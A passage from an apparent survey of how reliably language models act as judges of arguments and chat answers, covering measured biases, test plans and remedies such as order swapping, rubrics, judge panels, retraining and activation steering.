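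They also found that kappa on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 points lower than raw agreement with people for every judge. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance explains only part of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a raw agreement of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.511. The raw agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties, so chance agreement should be about 50%, which would give a kappa of (0.849 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.70. Most of the difference between 0.70 and 0.511 probably comes from ties, which the kappa seems to include. The low kappas may therefore mean that judges and people disagree more about what counts as a tie than about which answer is better.

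A good result on one benchmark doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. A developer who wants a model to grade arguments therefore has to test it on arguments.

### Judges that return only probabilities

A typed decision model receives a text and a question with a fixed set of answers, and returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. These models are cheap to run, and their results are very repeatable. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared eight of them with seven LLM judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, using Ye and colleagues' controlled edits to chat, maths and science answers.

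To separate bias from noise, they took the share of verdicts that changed after the edit and subtracted the share that changed when the same question was repeated, much as Bellibatlu and colleagues did for rewording. They counted a bias only if the difference was clearly above 5 percentage points. Six of the eight typed decision models gave the same verdict more than 99.7% of the time when they judged the same chat answers again, but every model was biased in three to eight of the twelve tests. By this standard, all eight were sensitive to order, while none of the five LLM judges from 2026 was.

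Without the correction for noise, consistency made the typed decision models look less biased than they were. The typical one changed fewer verdicts after an edit than the typical 2026 LLM judge in eight of eleven tests, but after the correction it did better in only three. Noise can also hide a bias. Solar Decide had the fewest confirmed biases, but it changed about one in ten verdicts on repeated chat prompts, and seven of its tests were inconclusive.

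Emotional tone had the largest effect. When the better answer was rewritten in an emotional tone, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model fell from 99% to 42%. Some of this drop may reflect sound judgement, because the better answers in this set were better only in clarity and coherence, which the rewriting could have damaged. Tone affected the 2026 LLM judges about as much.

Confidence was again a poor guide to whether a verdict would hold. Adding an emotional tone to the better answer reversed about half of the verdicts that the typed decision models had given with more than 90% confidence. Models whose probabilities matched their accuracy more closely were no less biased. That match is measured on unedited answers, so it can't show how a judge will react to an irrelevant change.

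### Verdicts that do not follow the criteria

A judge can also be consistent while grading something other than what the prompt asks for. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested for this on Arena-Hard Auto, a chat benchmark. Four older judges scored answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The researchers tried to predict the verdict from the judge's own scores:

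overall = β₀ + β₁ × correctness + … + β₅ × style + error.

Another version of the equation included squares and products of the scores. The better equation left unexplained 26% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and up to 90% for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges didn't follow their instructions. But the prompt told the judge to consider how much each criterion should count for each question, and a single set of weights can't capture that. If correctness matters most for a maths question and style for a poem, a single set of weights will leave some variation unexplained even when the judge follows the prompt perfectly. It is still hard to explain 90% unexplained variation this way.

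Most pairs of criteria also produced almost the same ranking of the competing models, with correlations above 0.93. The judges may have scored one general impression five times, although better models may also be better on every criterion. This overlap was hard to see in the final ranking, because scores on the five criteria explained 99.8% of its variation. Averaging over 500 questions cancels much of the unexplained variation in single verdicts, so a ranking that the criteria explain well doesn't show that a judge applied them to each answer.

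### Noticing when an argument gets worse

A judge that gave every argument the same score would pass every test that uses only harmless edits. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures both invariance, the share of harmless edits that leave the verdict unchanged, and sensitivity, the share of meaningful edits that change it. The constant judge has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. A judge that changed its verdict after every edit would have the opposite scores but the same average, so both numbers are needed to tell the two judges apart.

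The meaningful edits made a scientific claim go further than its evidence supports. Some widened the claim, for example from one river basin to all basins, and others made it more certain by removing words such as "may". Three people checked each edit without knowing which version was the original. The harmless edits changed only formatting, word order or tone. The judges gave graded scores, and the researchers set a cut-off for each judge so that at least 90% of harmless edits left its verdict unchanged.

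Average invariance across seven judges was 94.5%, but average sensitivity was only 31.9%. Even the most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed 44% of the meaningful edits. The judges detected edits that widened a claim (38%) more often than edits that made it more certain (26%). They responded to overreach far more often than to harmless edits, and a less strict cut-off would have raised their sensitivity. Most of the judges were small or inexpensive models, so the result may not hold for the strongest ones. But overreach is common in arguments, and a judge that misses it will overrate bold conclusions.

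A judge that agrees with human labels still needs this test. Chen and colleagues trained a simple program on surface features such as length and formatting, and it predicted 67.4% of people's choices on MT-Bench. A judge could therefore agree with people fairly often without assessing the content.

### A test plan for the library arguments

Norman and colleagues recommend correcting agreement for chance, swapping the order of the answers, repeating each prompt at least three times, using at least two benchmarks, and checking highly repeatable judges for position bias. A judge that graded clarity instead of argument quality could pass all five checks if the clearer answers in the benchmarks were usually the better ones. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) goes further by including both edits that should change the verdict and edits that shouldn't. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*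 (2026) adds a test of whether different judges make the same mistakes. An argument judge needs several tests, since each can miss faults that another detects.

| Test | What a good result rules out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the prompt | Large random error | Any bias that is the same in every run |
| Swap the order, reword the instructions and look for cycles | Strong dependence on the form of the question | A bias that is the same in every form |
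| Change the author, tone, length or side, but not the reasoning | A large bias of the kind tested | Other biases, and a judge that never changes its score |
| Weaken the reasoning | A judge that ignores this kind of flaw | Other flaws, and scores that are too high or low overall |
| Compare the scores for sub-dimensions with the main score | A main score unrelated to the stated criteria | Errors in the sub-dimension scores |
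| Compare with a panel of experts | A large systematic difference from those experts | Errors that the experts share |

Suppose a developer wants to rate local sufficiency from 1 to 7. The experts gave the supported argument a 6. The hypothetical judge that leans towards Sunday opening and the one that grades clarity both gave it a 4 in all five runs. The developer writes four new versions of the argument and asks the experts to score them. The numbers below are invented.

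| Version of the supported argument | Experts | Leaning judge | Clarity judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Figures and conclusion reversed: 310 visitors on Sundays, 40 on Saturdays, so the library should open | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Two sentences added about how much everyone values libraries | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| All the visitor numbers removed | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Conclusion widened to "no library should open on Sundays" | 3 | 1 | 4 |

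As before, reversing the conclusion exposes only the leaning judge. Removing the visitor numbers exposes the clarity judge, because the argument becomes shorter and easier to read but loses much of its support.

Another edit tests whether the judge scores the dimensions separately. Deleting the sentence about the lockers removes the answer to an objection, so it should lower the global sufficiency score much more than the local sufficiency score. If both scores fall equally, the judge may be scoring a general impression.

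The developer should also show the judge the supported argument and the bare assertion together, in both orders, and repeat every prompt to measure how much its answers vary by chance.

One pair can't validate a judge, so the developer has to repeat the plan on many topics, with the better argument on each side equally often. If 10% of verdicts flip, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points with 100 pairs and 3 with 400. Several experts should score each argument. The developer should hold back some topics until the prompt is final, since a prompt adjusted to fit the test arguments will look better on them than on new ones.

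## Prompts, rubrics and panels as remedies

A developer who can't retrain a judge can still change its prompt, run it more than once or add other judges. *Judging the Judges* compared several of these remedies on chat answers, using five models from 2024 and 2025. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the reference labels. The first number in each cell comes from 400 human-labelled MT-Bench comparisons, with ties allowed. The second comes from 200 pairs in LLMBar, a benchmark where one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing.

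| Judge | Plain prompt | Both orders | Rubric | Step-by-step reasoning | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 / 83.5 | 66.7 / 76.0 | 66.0 / 84.0 | 66.2 / 83.5 | 65.5 / 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 / 74.0 | 58.8 / 70.0 | 60.0 / 74.0 | 65.2 / 87.0 | 69.5 / 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 / 73.4 | 66.5 / 62.3 | 64.0 / 71.9 | 65.4 / 76.4 | 65.7 / 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 / 66.5 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 67.2 / 58.5 | 66.0 / 70.5 | 69.5 / 53.5 |
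| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 / 80.0 | 68.2 / 78.5 | 65.5 / 82.0 | 65.5 / 83.0 | 71.0 / 81.0 |

Only three of the gains on MT-Bench were statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons: Claude's with reasoning, and Claude's and Gemini Flash's with all three remedies. Combining all three made Flash, a cheap model, the best judge on MT-Bench, at about $0.001 per verdict, but lowered Llama's score on LLMBar by 13 points. Reasoning was the only remedy that never lowered a score.

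### Judging in both orders

Running each comparison in both orders counters position bias but doubles the number of model calls. The developer also has to decide what to do when the two verdicts disagree. *Judging the Judges* counted disagreements as ties, which explains why the remedy helped on one benchmark and hurt on the other.

People called 24% of the MT-Bench comparisons ties, while four of the five model judges called ties only 3% to 4% of the time with the plain prompt. Judging each pair in both orders raised Flash's ties from 17 to 51. This corrected 31 of Flash's verdicts and made 12 correct ones wrong, so the new ties were probably mostly on pairs that people also called ties.

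On LLMBar one answer is always better, so a tie is always wrong. Let r be the share of pairs that a judge gets right in both orders and f the share on which its verdict flips. A flipped pair is right in exactly one order, so the judge's accuracy with a single order is on average

r + f/2.

If every flip becomes a tie, accuracy falls to r. GPT-4o's loss of 11 points therefore suggests a flip rate of about 22%. Accuracy falls because verdicts that were right only because of the order of the answers no longer count as correct, not because the judge has become worse at telling the answers apart.

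Averaging scores keeps more information than declaring ties. Suppose a judge puts the supported library argument 1.5 points ahead of a rival when it comes first and 0.5 points behind when it comes second. The average is a lead of 0.5 points, and the judge's lean of 1 point towards the first position cancels out. Declaring a tie would discard that lead. The lean cancels exactly only if it is the same size in both orders.

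Stronger judges still need this remedy, though less than weaker ones do. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that the flip rate on LLMBar was 32% for a very small Qwen model and between 12% and 15% for recent MiniMax models.

### Hiding the author

Deleting the author's name takes almost no effort and prevents it from affecting the verdict. Reading the judge's explanations is no substitute. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that judges most favoured text labelled as an expert's, followed by a person's, an LLM's and text of unknown origin, but almost never mentioned the label in their explanations.

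Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, measured the effect of labels separately from writing style. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 story elements from a shared list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then rated the selections from 1 to 7. The same selections scored about 0.4 points higher when labelled "your own selection" than when labelled "another language model", regardless of who had made them. All ten judges showed this difference.

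Without labels, the models didn't favour their own selections once the analysis accounted for selection quality and judge strictness. This result depends partly on leaving out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, although a second analysis with all ten judges also found no significant self-preference.

Hiding names works less well when the models write the text themselves. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from doctors and then ranked all eight answers without names. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. All eight judges did this, and the preference appeared with and without a rubric. Revealing the names reduced it by only 0.09 positions.

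The judges may have favoured their own answers because they recognised the style, or because the same preferences shape a model's answers and its scores. A model that treats dosages as essential will include them in its own answers and give other answers higher scores for including them, even if it can't identify who wrote them. Blinding can't remove this preference, so a developer who wants to rate a model's arguments should use a different model as the judge, as well as hiding the names.

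Hiding authorship from a judge matters more on some topics than on others. In *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026), revealing which model had written an answer hardly changed scores on factual questions but shifted them significantly on geopolitically sensitive ones, which are closer to the topics people argue about. The paper also proposes proving that a judge was blind by entering its scores in a tamper-proof record before anyone discloses the authors. But the text itself can still reveal its author. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) notes that writing style and especially the choice of references can carry strong clues to identity.

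### Scoring each dimension separately

A judge that gives one overall score may be grading clarity when the developer cares about sufficiency. The remedy is to define each dimension and ask about it in a separate prompt, so that the judge can't base one score on another. If the developer needs one number, it is safer to fix the weights in advance and calculate the total outside the judge.

Most published tests use a weaker version, with all the criteria in one prompt. In *Judging the Judges*, the judge scored five criteria and then gave a verdict that didn't have to follow from those scores. The changes on MT-Bench ranged from −1.0 to +2.2 points, and none was significant. A self-written rubric made verdicts only somewhat more stable in Feng and colleagues' Sage test.

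Detailed rules can help much more. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) wrote separate rubrics for different kinds of chat answers. The safety rubrics defined a proper refusal and listed mistakes to penalise, including refusing a harmless request. These rubrics raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 84.2% to 95.3% on safety questions and used about a quarter more computation. On ordinary chat, the rubric lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 93.2%.

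A rubric seems to help most when written rules can capture what makes an answer good. In judging arguments, it is easier to write a rule for whether the writer answers an obvious objection than for whether the reasons are sufficient.

Using a separate prompt for each dimension also requires more model calls. Wachsmuth and colleagues' 11 sub-dimensions would take 11 prompts per argument, or 22 for a pair compared in both orders. Separate prompts don't protect against belief bias either, because a judge that accepts the argument's conclusion may raise all 11 scores.

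### Instructions to ignore irrelevant features

Telling a judge to ignore length, tone or formatting takes only a sentence in the prompt, but the judge may also start to ignore differences that matter. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) found this with citations in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*.

They first gave GPT-5.5 pairs of answers with the same content. In each pair, only one answer had source labels and similar displays of evidence. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 85.8% of the time. Stricter instructions to ignore citations removed this preference in all three commercial judges they tested.

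A further test used 100 pairs in which both final answers were correct, but one version had citations and left out or weakened a necessary step in the evidence. Two people independently preferred the complete version in 91 of these pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it every time with the plain prompt, 71.5% of the time when told to put correctness first, and only 11% of the time with the strictest prompt. GPT-5.5 fell from 100% with the plain prompt to 2% with the strictest. When the judges stopped choosing the complete version, they almost always declared a tie. On pairs where one final answer was plainly wrong, their accuracy stayed at 93% or higher, so a test that used only obvious mistakes would have missed the problem.

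The strictest prompt was meant as a stress test, and some of these ties may have occurred because the judge was following instructions. If a prompt says that correctness comes first, a judge can reasonably call two correct answers equal. There is a similar danger with arguments, where a judge told to "ignore impressive statistics" might disregard the attendance figures that are the main evidence in the supported library argument.

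More ties don't always make a judge worse, since human raters also called most pairs ties when the quality gap was very slight. To tell whether the extra ties are justified, a developer has to compare the judge's ties with people's, both on pairs that differ in quality and on pairs that don't.

Zhao, Wang and Chen's alternative, TRACE, first has a model turn each answer into a standard record of its conclusion, evidence, reasoning and omissions, without the citation display. The judge then compares the records. This restored the share of correct choices to 96.5–100% in five models, but it cost more than five times as much as a single prompt, or about $20 per 1,000 comparisons with GPT-5.5. The first step may also do much of the judging, because the record has a place to note missing support.

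A simpler remedy is to remove the biasing feature from the text before judging. In *Judging the Judges*, four of the five judges strongly preferred text with headings, bullet points and bold type to plain text with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, they chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time. Converting every text to plain prose removes this cue without an extra call to the judge.

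Neither instructing the judge nor editing its input works well against belief bias. Telling the judge to set aside its agreement with the conclusion failed in Zahraei and colleagues' tests. A developer also can't delete the conclusion if the judge has to decide whether the premises support it.

### Explicit reasoning

Reasoning before the verdict should help a judge that overlooks something or reacts to a superficial cue. Jayarao and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B's thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They changed an irrelevant feature of each comparison and measured how often the verdict stayed the same.

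| What changed | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| The order of the answers | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| A claim that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| A named author, such as "ChatGPT" | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| The author's social group | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| An irrelevant detail about the author | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Padding added to the worse answer | 73.9% | 83.5% |
| Average | 85.3% | 91.1% |

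Thinking also raised accuracy by 10.5 points and used 1.8 times the computation. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt instead raised accuracy by 4.5 points and used about eight times the computation. The model sampled its answers at random in both modes, so less random variation could account for part of the gain in consistency.

For belief bias, the evidence is mixed. Asking for explicit reasoning made one model's bias much stronger in Zahraei and colleagues' debate test. *Martingale Score* (2025) reports that LLM reasoning tends to entrench beliefs. The title refers to a rule that a rational reasoner's beliefs should follow:

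expected belief after reasoning = belief before reasoning.

If a judge is 70% sure of a claim and can expect further thought to make it 80% sure, it should be 80% sure already. A judge whose reasoning regularly strengthens its initial belief breaks this rule. However, *DERELAB* found that thinking mode suppressed Qwen3-32B's tendency to stick with an earlier conclusion.

Reasoning can improve a model's consistency and worsen its belief bias at the same time, because tests of consistency and belief bias measure different things. Reasoning can help a model disregard irrelevant details, such as the order of the answers or an author's volunteer work. But it also starts from claims the model already treats as true, so the model may find more reasons for conclusions it favours and more objections to others.

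Suppose the judge that leans towards Sunday opening prefers the bare assertion to the supported argument in 70% of runs without reasoning and in 90% with it. If an irrelevant edit has no effect at all, its verdicts before and after the edit will match

0.7² + 0.3² = 58%

of the time without reasoning and 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% with it. The judge looks much more robust, yet its accuracy has fallen from 30% to 10%.

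Reasoning can also strengthen a preference for padding. In *Judging the Judges*, the step-by-step prompt increased the preference for longer answers in four of the five judges and left the fifth unchanged. GPT-4o went from almost no preference to choosing the padded answer 26 points more often than the shorter one. Jayarao and colleagues' padding test gave the opposite result. This may be because they padded wrong answers, which a judge can reject by checking the facts, whereas both answers in *Judging the Judges* had the same content.

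### Panels of different models

A panel averages or counts the verdicts of several models, so that one model's peculiar mistakes have less influence. How well this works depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. If n judges' errors each have variance σ² and every pair of judges has an error correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

With five judges and a correlation of 0.6, the variance is 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68 times a single judge's. The typical error, which is the square root of the variance, falls by only 18%. The table gives the variance as a share of a single judge's.

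| Correlation between errors | 5 judges | 10 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 36% | 28% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 52% | 46% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 68% | 64% | 60% |

A panel of n judges with correlation ρ gives the same variance as n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent judges. For five judges with a correlation of 0.6, that is 5/3.4, or about 1.5.

A correlation of 0.6 between judges' errors is realistic for strong models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of pairs of chat answers. The average correlation was 0.56 on one benchmark and 0.60 on another, although the models came from three different companies. With errors this correlated, the three judges were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

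Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the benchmark. The three judges were right about 92% of the time on the first benchmark. Suppose that 4% of its labels are wrong and that each judge independently makes a real mistake on 4% of pairs. The judges would then appear to be right 92% of the time, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.46 because they would be marked wrong together on the mislabeled pairs. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels on weaker judges and found little effect, but weaker judges make so many mistakes that a few wrong labels hardly change their results.

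Adding weaker models makes a panel's errors less alike but doesn't always make the panel more accurate. On the first benchmark, a mixed panel of 11 strong and weak judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges. On the second benchmark, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

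*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a task closer to judging arguments, in which models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Answers counted as correct if they matched the majority view of 100 people per item. Nine models from seven developers were equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Asking the models to reason first made their errors more alike and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

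Kohli emphasises that the panel barely beat its best member, which scored 71.8%, and clearly lost to it on two similar tasks. But a developer needs labelled examples to know which judge is best. The nine judges' average accuracy was 67.5%, so the panel still did better on average than a judge picked at random.

The formula describes errors that vary from judge to judge. A belief that all the judges share pushes every score in the same direction, and adding judges doesn't correct for it any better than repeating one judge does. If every member of a panel leans towards Sunday opening, they might choose the bare assertion unanimously, which would look like strong evidence. Using models from different companies helps only if the models hold different beliefs. Discussion doesn't solve the problem either, since debate made judges less consistent in Ma and colleagues' experiments.

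Close agreement among LLM judges can be misleading. In one case from *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners gave a law exam answer 1, 7 and 8 points, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5. The examiner who gave 1 point objected that the answer left out the decisive legal provision. GPT-5.4 Pro identified the same omission but rated it as minor. Averaging the three models' scores would give a precise-looking result without settling how much the omission should count.

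### Separating quality from shared bias

*CARE*, a method by Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), tries to remove biases that several judges share without using human labels. In simplified form, it assumes that judge j gives text i the score

a_j × q_i + b_j × c_i + error,

where q is the text's quality and c is a confounder, something else that affects several judges, such as length. The weights a_j and b_j show how strongly each judge responds to them.

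CARE works in three steps:

1. It measures how the judges' scores rise and fall together across many texts.
2. It separates links between particular judges from the few factors that affect many of them.
3. It takes the strongest shared factor to be quality and combines the judges' scores according to how strongly each one reflects it.

If half of the judges favour long texts, for example, their scores will rise and fall together in a way the other judges' scores don't, and CARE can discount that pattern. A second version, for yes-or-no and preference verdicts, compares three groups of judges at a time.

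Zhao, Shin and colleagues tested CARE on 12 datasets with 11 to 20 open models of up to 14 billion parameters. The largest reported cut in error, 26.8%, is relative to a majority vote, which is a crude way to combine numerical scores. Compared with a simple average on the same dataset, the cut was about 9%. Across the six datasets with numerical scores, CARE reduced error by an average of 17% compared with simple averaging. On the other six datasets, the version of CARE for preferences always beat simple averaging, although an older method did slightly better on one. The version for numerical scores did worse than simple averaging on three of those six.

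CARE assumes that quality is the strongest factor the judges' scores share. With polished arguments on a divisive issue, the strongest shared factor could instead be which side each argument takes. CARE would then treat the judges' political agreement as quality. Zhao, Shin and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated texts to pick the right factor when this assumption is in doubt.

That won't help if all the judges are biased to the same degree. Suppose every judge gives the confounder k times as much weight as quality, so that b_j = k × a_j. Each score becomes

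a_j × (q_i + k × c_i) + error.

CARE can discount a bias that is stronger in some judges than in others. If the bias is equally strong in all of them, every judge's score combines quality and bias in the same way, so comparing the judges cannot separate the two. Detecting such a bias requires evidence from outside the panel.

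## Retraining judges and correcting scores

New prompts and extra judges leave the judge model unchanged. A developer using an open model can also retrain it or alter its internal calculations, and anyone can adjust a judge's scores afterward.

### Training on tempting wrong answers

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, a set of 4,504 pairs of chat answers covering 12 biases. The researchers began with pairs in which people had preferred one answer. To test for a bias towards a confident tone, for example, they had a model remove confident phrases from the better answer and add some to the worse one. A stronger model then checked that the better answer was still better, and the researchers discarded the pairs that failed. For other biases, they changed the order of the answers or added a claim that most people preferred the worse one.

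Bias sensitivity is the share of correct verdicts that become wrong after the change. It was 35.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude's figure exaggerates its bias because the measure excludes verdicts that go from wrong to right. Claude went from right to wrong on 384 pairs but from wrong to right on 291, so its accuracy fell by only 2 points. GPT-3.5's changes were far more one-sided (1,087 against 118), and its accuracy fell by 22 points.

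For training, GPT-4o wrote extra wrong answers that contained subtle mistakes and a biasing feature. Judges that explain their verdicts were first trained to imitate GPT-4o's explanations, then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each correct verdict and a penalty for a badly formatted reply.

Judges that return only a score learned by reducing a loss:

loss = −ln( e^(g/τ) / [e^(g/τ) + e^(w/τ) + Σ_i e^(b_i/τ)] ),

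where g is the better answer's score, w is the ordinary worse answer's, each b_i is the score of a worse answer with a biasing feature, and τ is 0.5. Suppose a judge gives the better answer 2, the ordinary worse answer 1 and a padded worse answer 2. Without the padded answer, the loss is only 0.13, so the judge has little left to learn from this example. With it, the loss is 0.76, and the judge can reduce it by lowering the padded answer's score.

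The biased examples reduce bias sensitivity much more than the new loss does. Adding them to a more conventional training method cut a Qwen2.5-7B judge's bias sensitivity from 33.3% to 14.4%. Under the new loss, it was 12.2% with the examples and 30.4% without them.

The table shows the results for a Qwen2.5-7B judge that explains its verdicts. The last four columns give its agreement with the reference labels on general tests of judges.

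| Training | Bias sensitivity | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RMB | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 68.3% | 37.1% | 59.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary pairs only | 20.7% | 80.4% | 53.4% | 61.6% | 61.8% |
| One biased pair to four ordinary ones | 10.8% | 79.7% | 49.7% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| Equal numbers of both | 11.9% | 75.2% | 48.0% | 53.2% | 56.5% |

The second row is the right baseline because much of the improvement on the general tests came from training itself. Compared with that row, training with a moderate number of biased pairs halved bias sensitivity and lowered scores on the general tests by 0.7 to 3.7 points. Using more biased pairs lowered these scores further and brought no further benefit.

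However, the judge may now be biased against the added features. After training, it was right on 77.4% of the biased pairs but only 72.1% of the originals. A judge that ignored the features should do about equally well on both. In the training examples for biases of style, the answer with the exaggerated feature was always wrong, so the judge could have learned to mark answers down for having it. Alternatively, the check on the rewritten pairs may have removed the harder ones. Adding the same features to the better answers would show which explanation is right.

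One of the 12 biases is a preference for specific details such as numbers, so a judge that has learned to discount numbers might mark down the supported library argument for its attendance figures. Belief bias is not among the 12. To train against it in the same way, a developer would need as many pairs in which the weaker argument reaches the conclusion the judge favours as pairs in which the stronger one does.

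### Training on collections of arguments

A developer can also train a model on arguments that people have already analysed or scored. *ArgInstruct* (Stahl, Park and colleagues, 2025) took 105 tasks from 30 collections of arguments, including Wachsmuth and colleagues' quality ratings, and used an LLM to generate about 52,000 more. Versions of Gemma, Google's open model, were then trained on these tasks together with general ones, with nine of the collections kept for testing. The models improved significantly on both familiar and new argument tasks and performed about the same as before on general language tasks.

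*ArgBench* reports less encouraging results. Open models trained on most of its 46 tasks had limited success overall on the tasks left out of training, one of which was rating arguments on Wachsmuth and colleagues' scale. They did better on some tasks that involved argument quality.

A new task doesn't necessarily involve a new topic. A judge trained on arguments about libraries might learn that good ones mention visitor numbers, which wouldn't help it score arguments about school uniforms. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) notes that few studies have rigorously tested LLM scoring on unseen essay questions. In one earlier study, models trained on 3,192 essays reached a weighted kappa of 0.81 with the reference scores, but the test essays answered the same eight questions as the training essays.

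It is therefore still unclear whether training on argument quality helps with unseen topics. To find out, researchers would have to exclude all arguments on some topics from the training data. They would also have to check for belief bias before and after training, because people's beliefs affect the scores they give, and a model trained on those scores could learn the same bias.

### Finding a bias inside the model

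Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, looked for bias in a judge's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the model calculates as it reads. They studied three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, which scored answers to questions in fields such as mathematics and medicine from 1 to 10. The method has three steps:

1. The judge scores an answer with and without an irrelevant cue, such as a note that most reviewers found it unhelpful.
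2. The researchers keep the cases in which the cue clearly moved the score.
3. They compare the activations with and without the cue, and summarise the differences as a single direction.

Suppose a layer had only two numbers, and the note changed them from (3, 1) to (3, 4) for one answer and from (5, 2) to (5, 5) for another. The bias direction would be (0, 1), because only the second number changed.

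The researchers then changed the activations at one layer while the judge was working:

new activation = old activation + α × direction,

where α sets the size and sign of the change. Adding the direction made the judge score an answer without the cue as if the cue were there. Subtracting it from an answer with the cue brought the score back almost to normal. Random directions of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect, so the result doesn't come from disturbing the model in just any way.

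The directions only partly carry over to other biases. Using the direction for one bias on another had an effect 2 to 2.5 times smaller than using that bias's own direction, but 2.8 to 4.5 times larger than using a random one.

The researchers selected cases in which scores changed, so the shared part could be a mechanism that lowers scores for any reason, good or bad. Subtracting the direction might then raise the score of an argument that deserved a low one. Xu and colleagues think the direction doesn't represent low quality in general, because it lies outside the main directions in which the activations vary. Subtracting it while the model judges answers with real flaws would test this more directly.

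The activations can also be used to detect judgements that a cue has lowered. A simple predictor based on them had an AUC of 0.82 on three sets of questions that were not used to find the directions. This means that, given a random lowered judgement and a random fair one, the predictor ranks them correctly 82% of the time. An LLM that read only the text did so 63% of the time. A developer could use the predictor to send doubtful cases to a person.

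Xu and colleagues describe changing the activations as a way to study bias, not as a remedy. The method requires access to the model's internal calculations, and the best value of α ranged from about 2 to 76 depending on the bias and the layer. Subtracting a direction from the activations for every text could also distort scores that were already fair, so they suggest making the change only when the activations show signs of the bias. Their seven cues didn't include agreement with a conclusion, so we don't know whether belief bias has one direction that works across topics.

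### Pulling judges towards a consensus

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, used agreement among judges in place of human labels. Ten models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote chat answers and judged one another's. Each judge's verdicts produced a set of Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a rating changes after every comparison:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result).

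The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is normally 32. If two models have equal ratings, the expected result is 0.5, so the winner gains 32 × 0.5 = 16 points.

UDA (Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment) adds a small neural network that adjusts K and the result for each comparison, based on how similar the two answers are to each other and to the answer the judge itself wrote. For instance, if the winner closely resembles the judge's own answer, the network might reduce K to 8 and the result to 0.7, and the winner would gain only 1.6 points. The network is trained to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all ten judges' ordinary ratings.

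On 100 new prompts, UDA raised the average correlation between a judge's ratings and human ratings from 0.65 to 0.81. But the plain average of the ten judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.89, so a developer who can run all ten would do better to average them. UDA is more useful for improving a single judge after the network has been trained.

Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows the danger of relying on agreement between judges. Without the information about the judge's own answer, the judges agreed with each other slightly more than under the full method, but their average correlation with human judgments fell to 0.51, below its starting value.

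Moving judges toward their consensus cannot remove a bias they share. Suppose an argument deserves a 4 and three judges give it 5.5, 6 and 6.5. Their errors are 1.5, 2 and 2.5 points, or 2 on average. If every judge moves to the consensus of 6, the average error is still 2 points, and the most accurate judge's error has grown from 1.5 to 2.

Zhang and colleagues' own theorem is consistent with this. In a simplified version of UDA, each judge's new error is

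α × (its old error) + (1 − α) × (the judges' average error),

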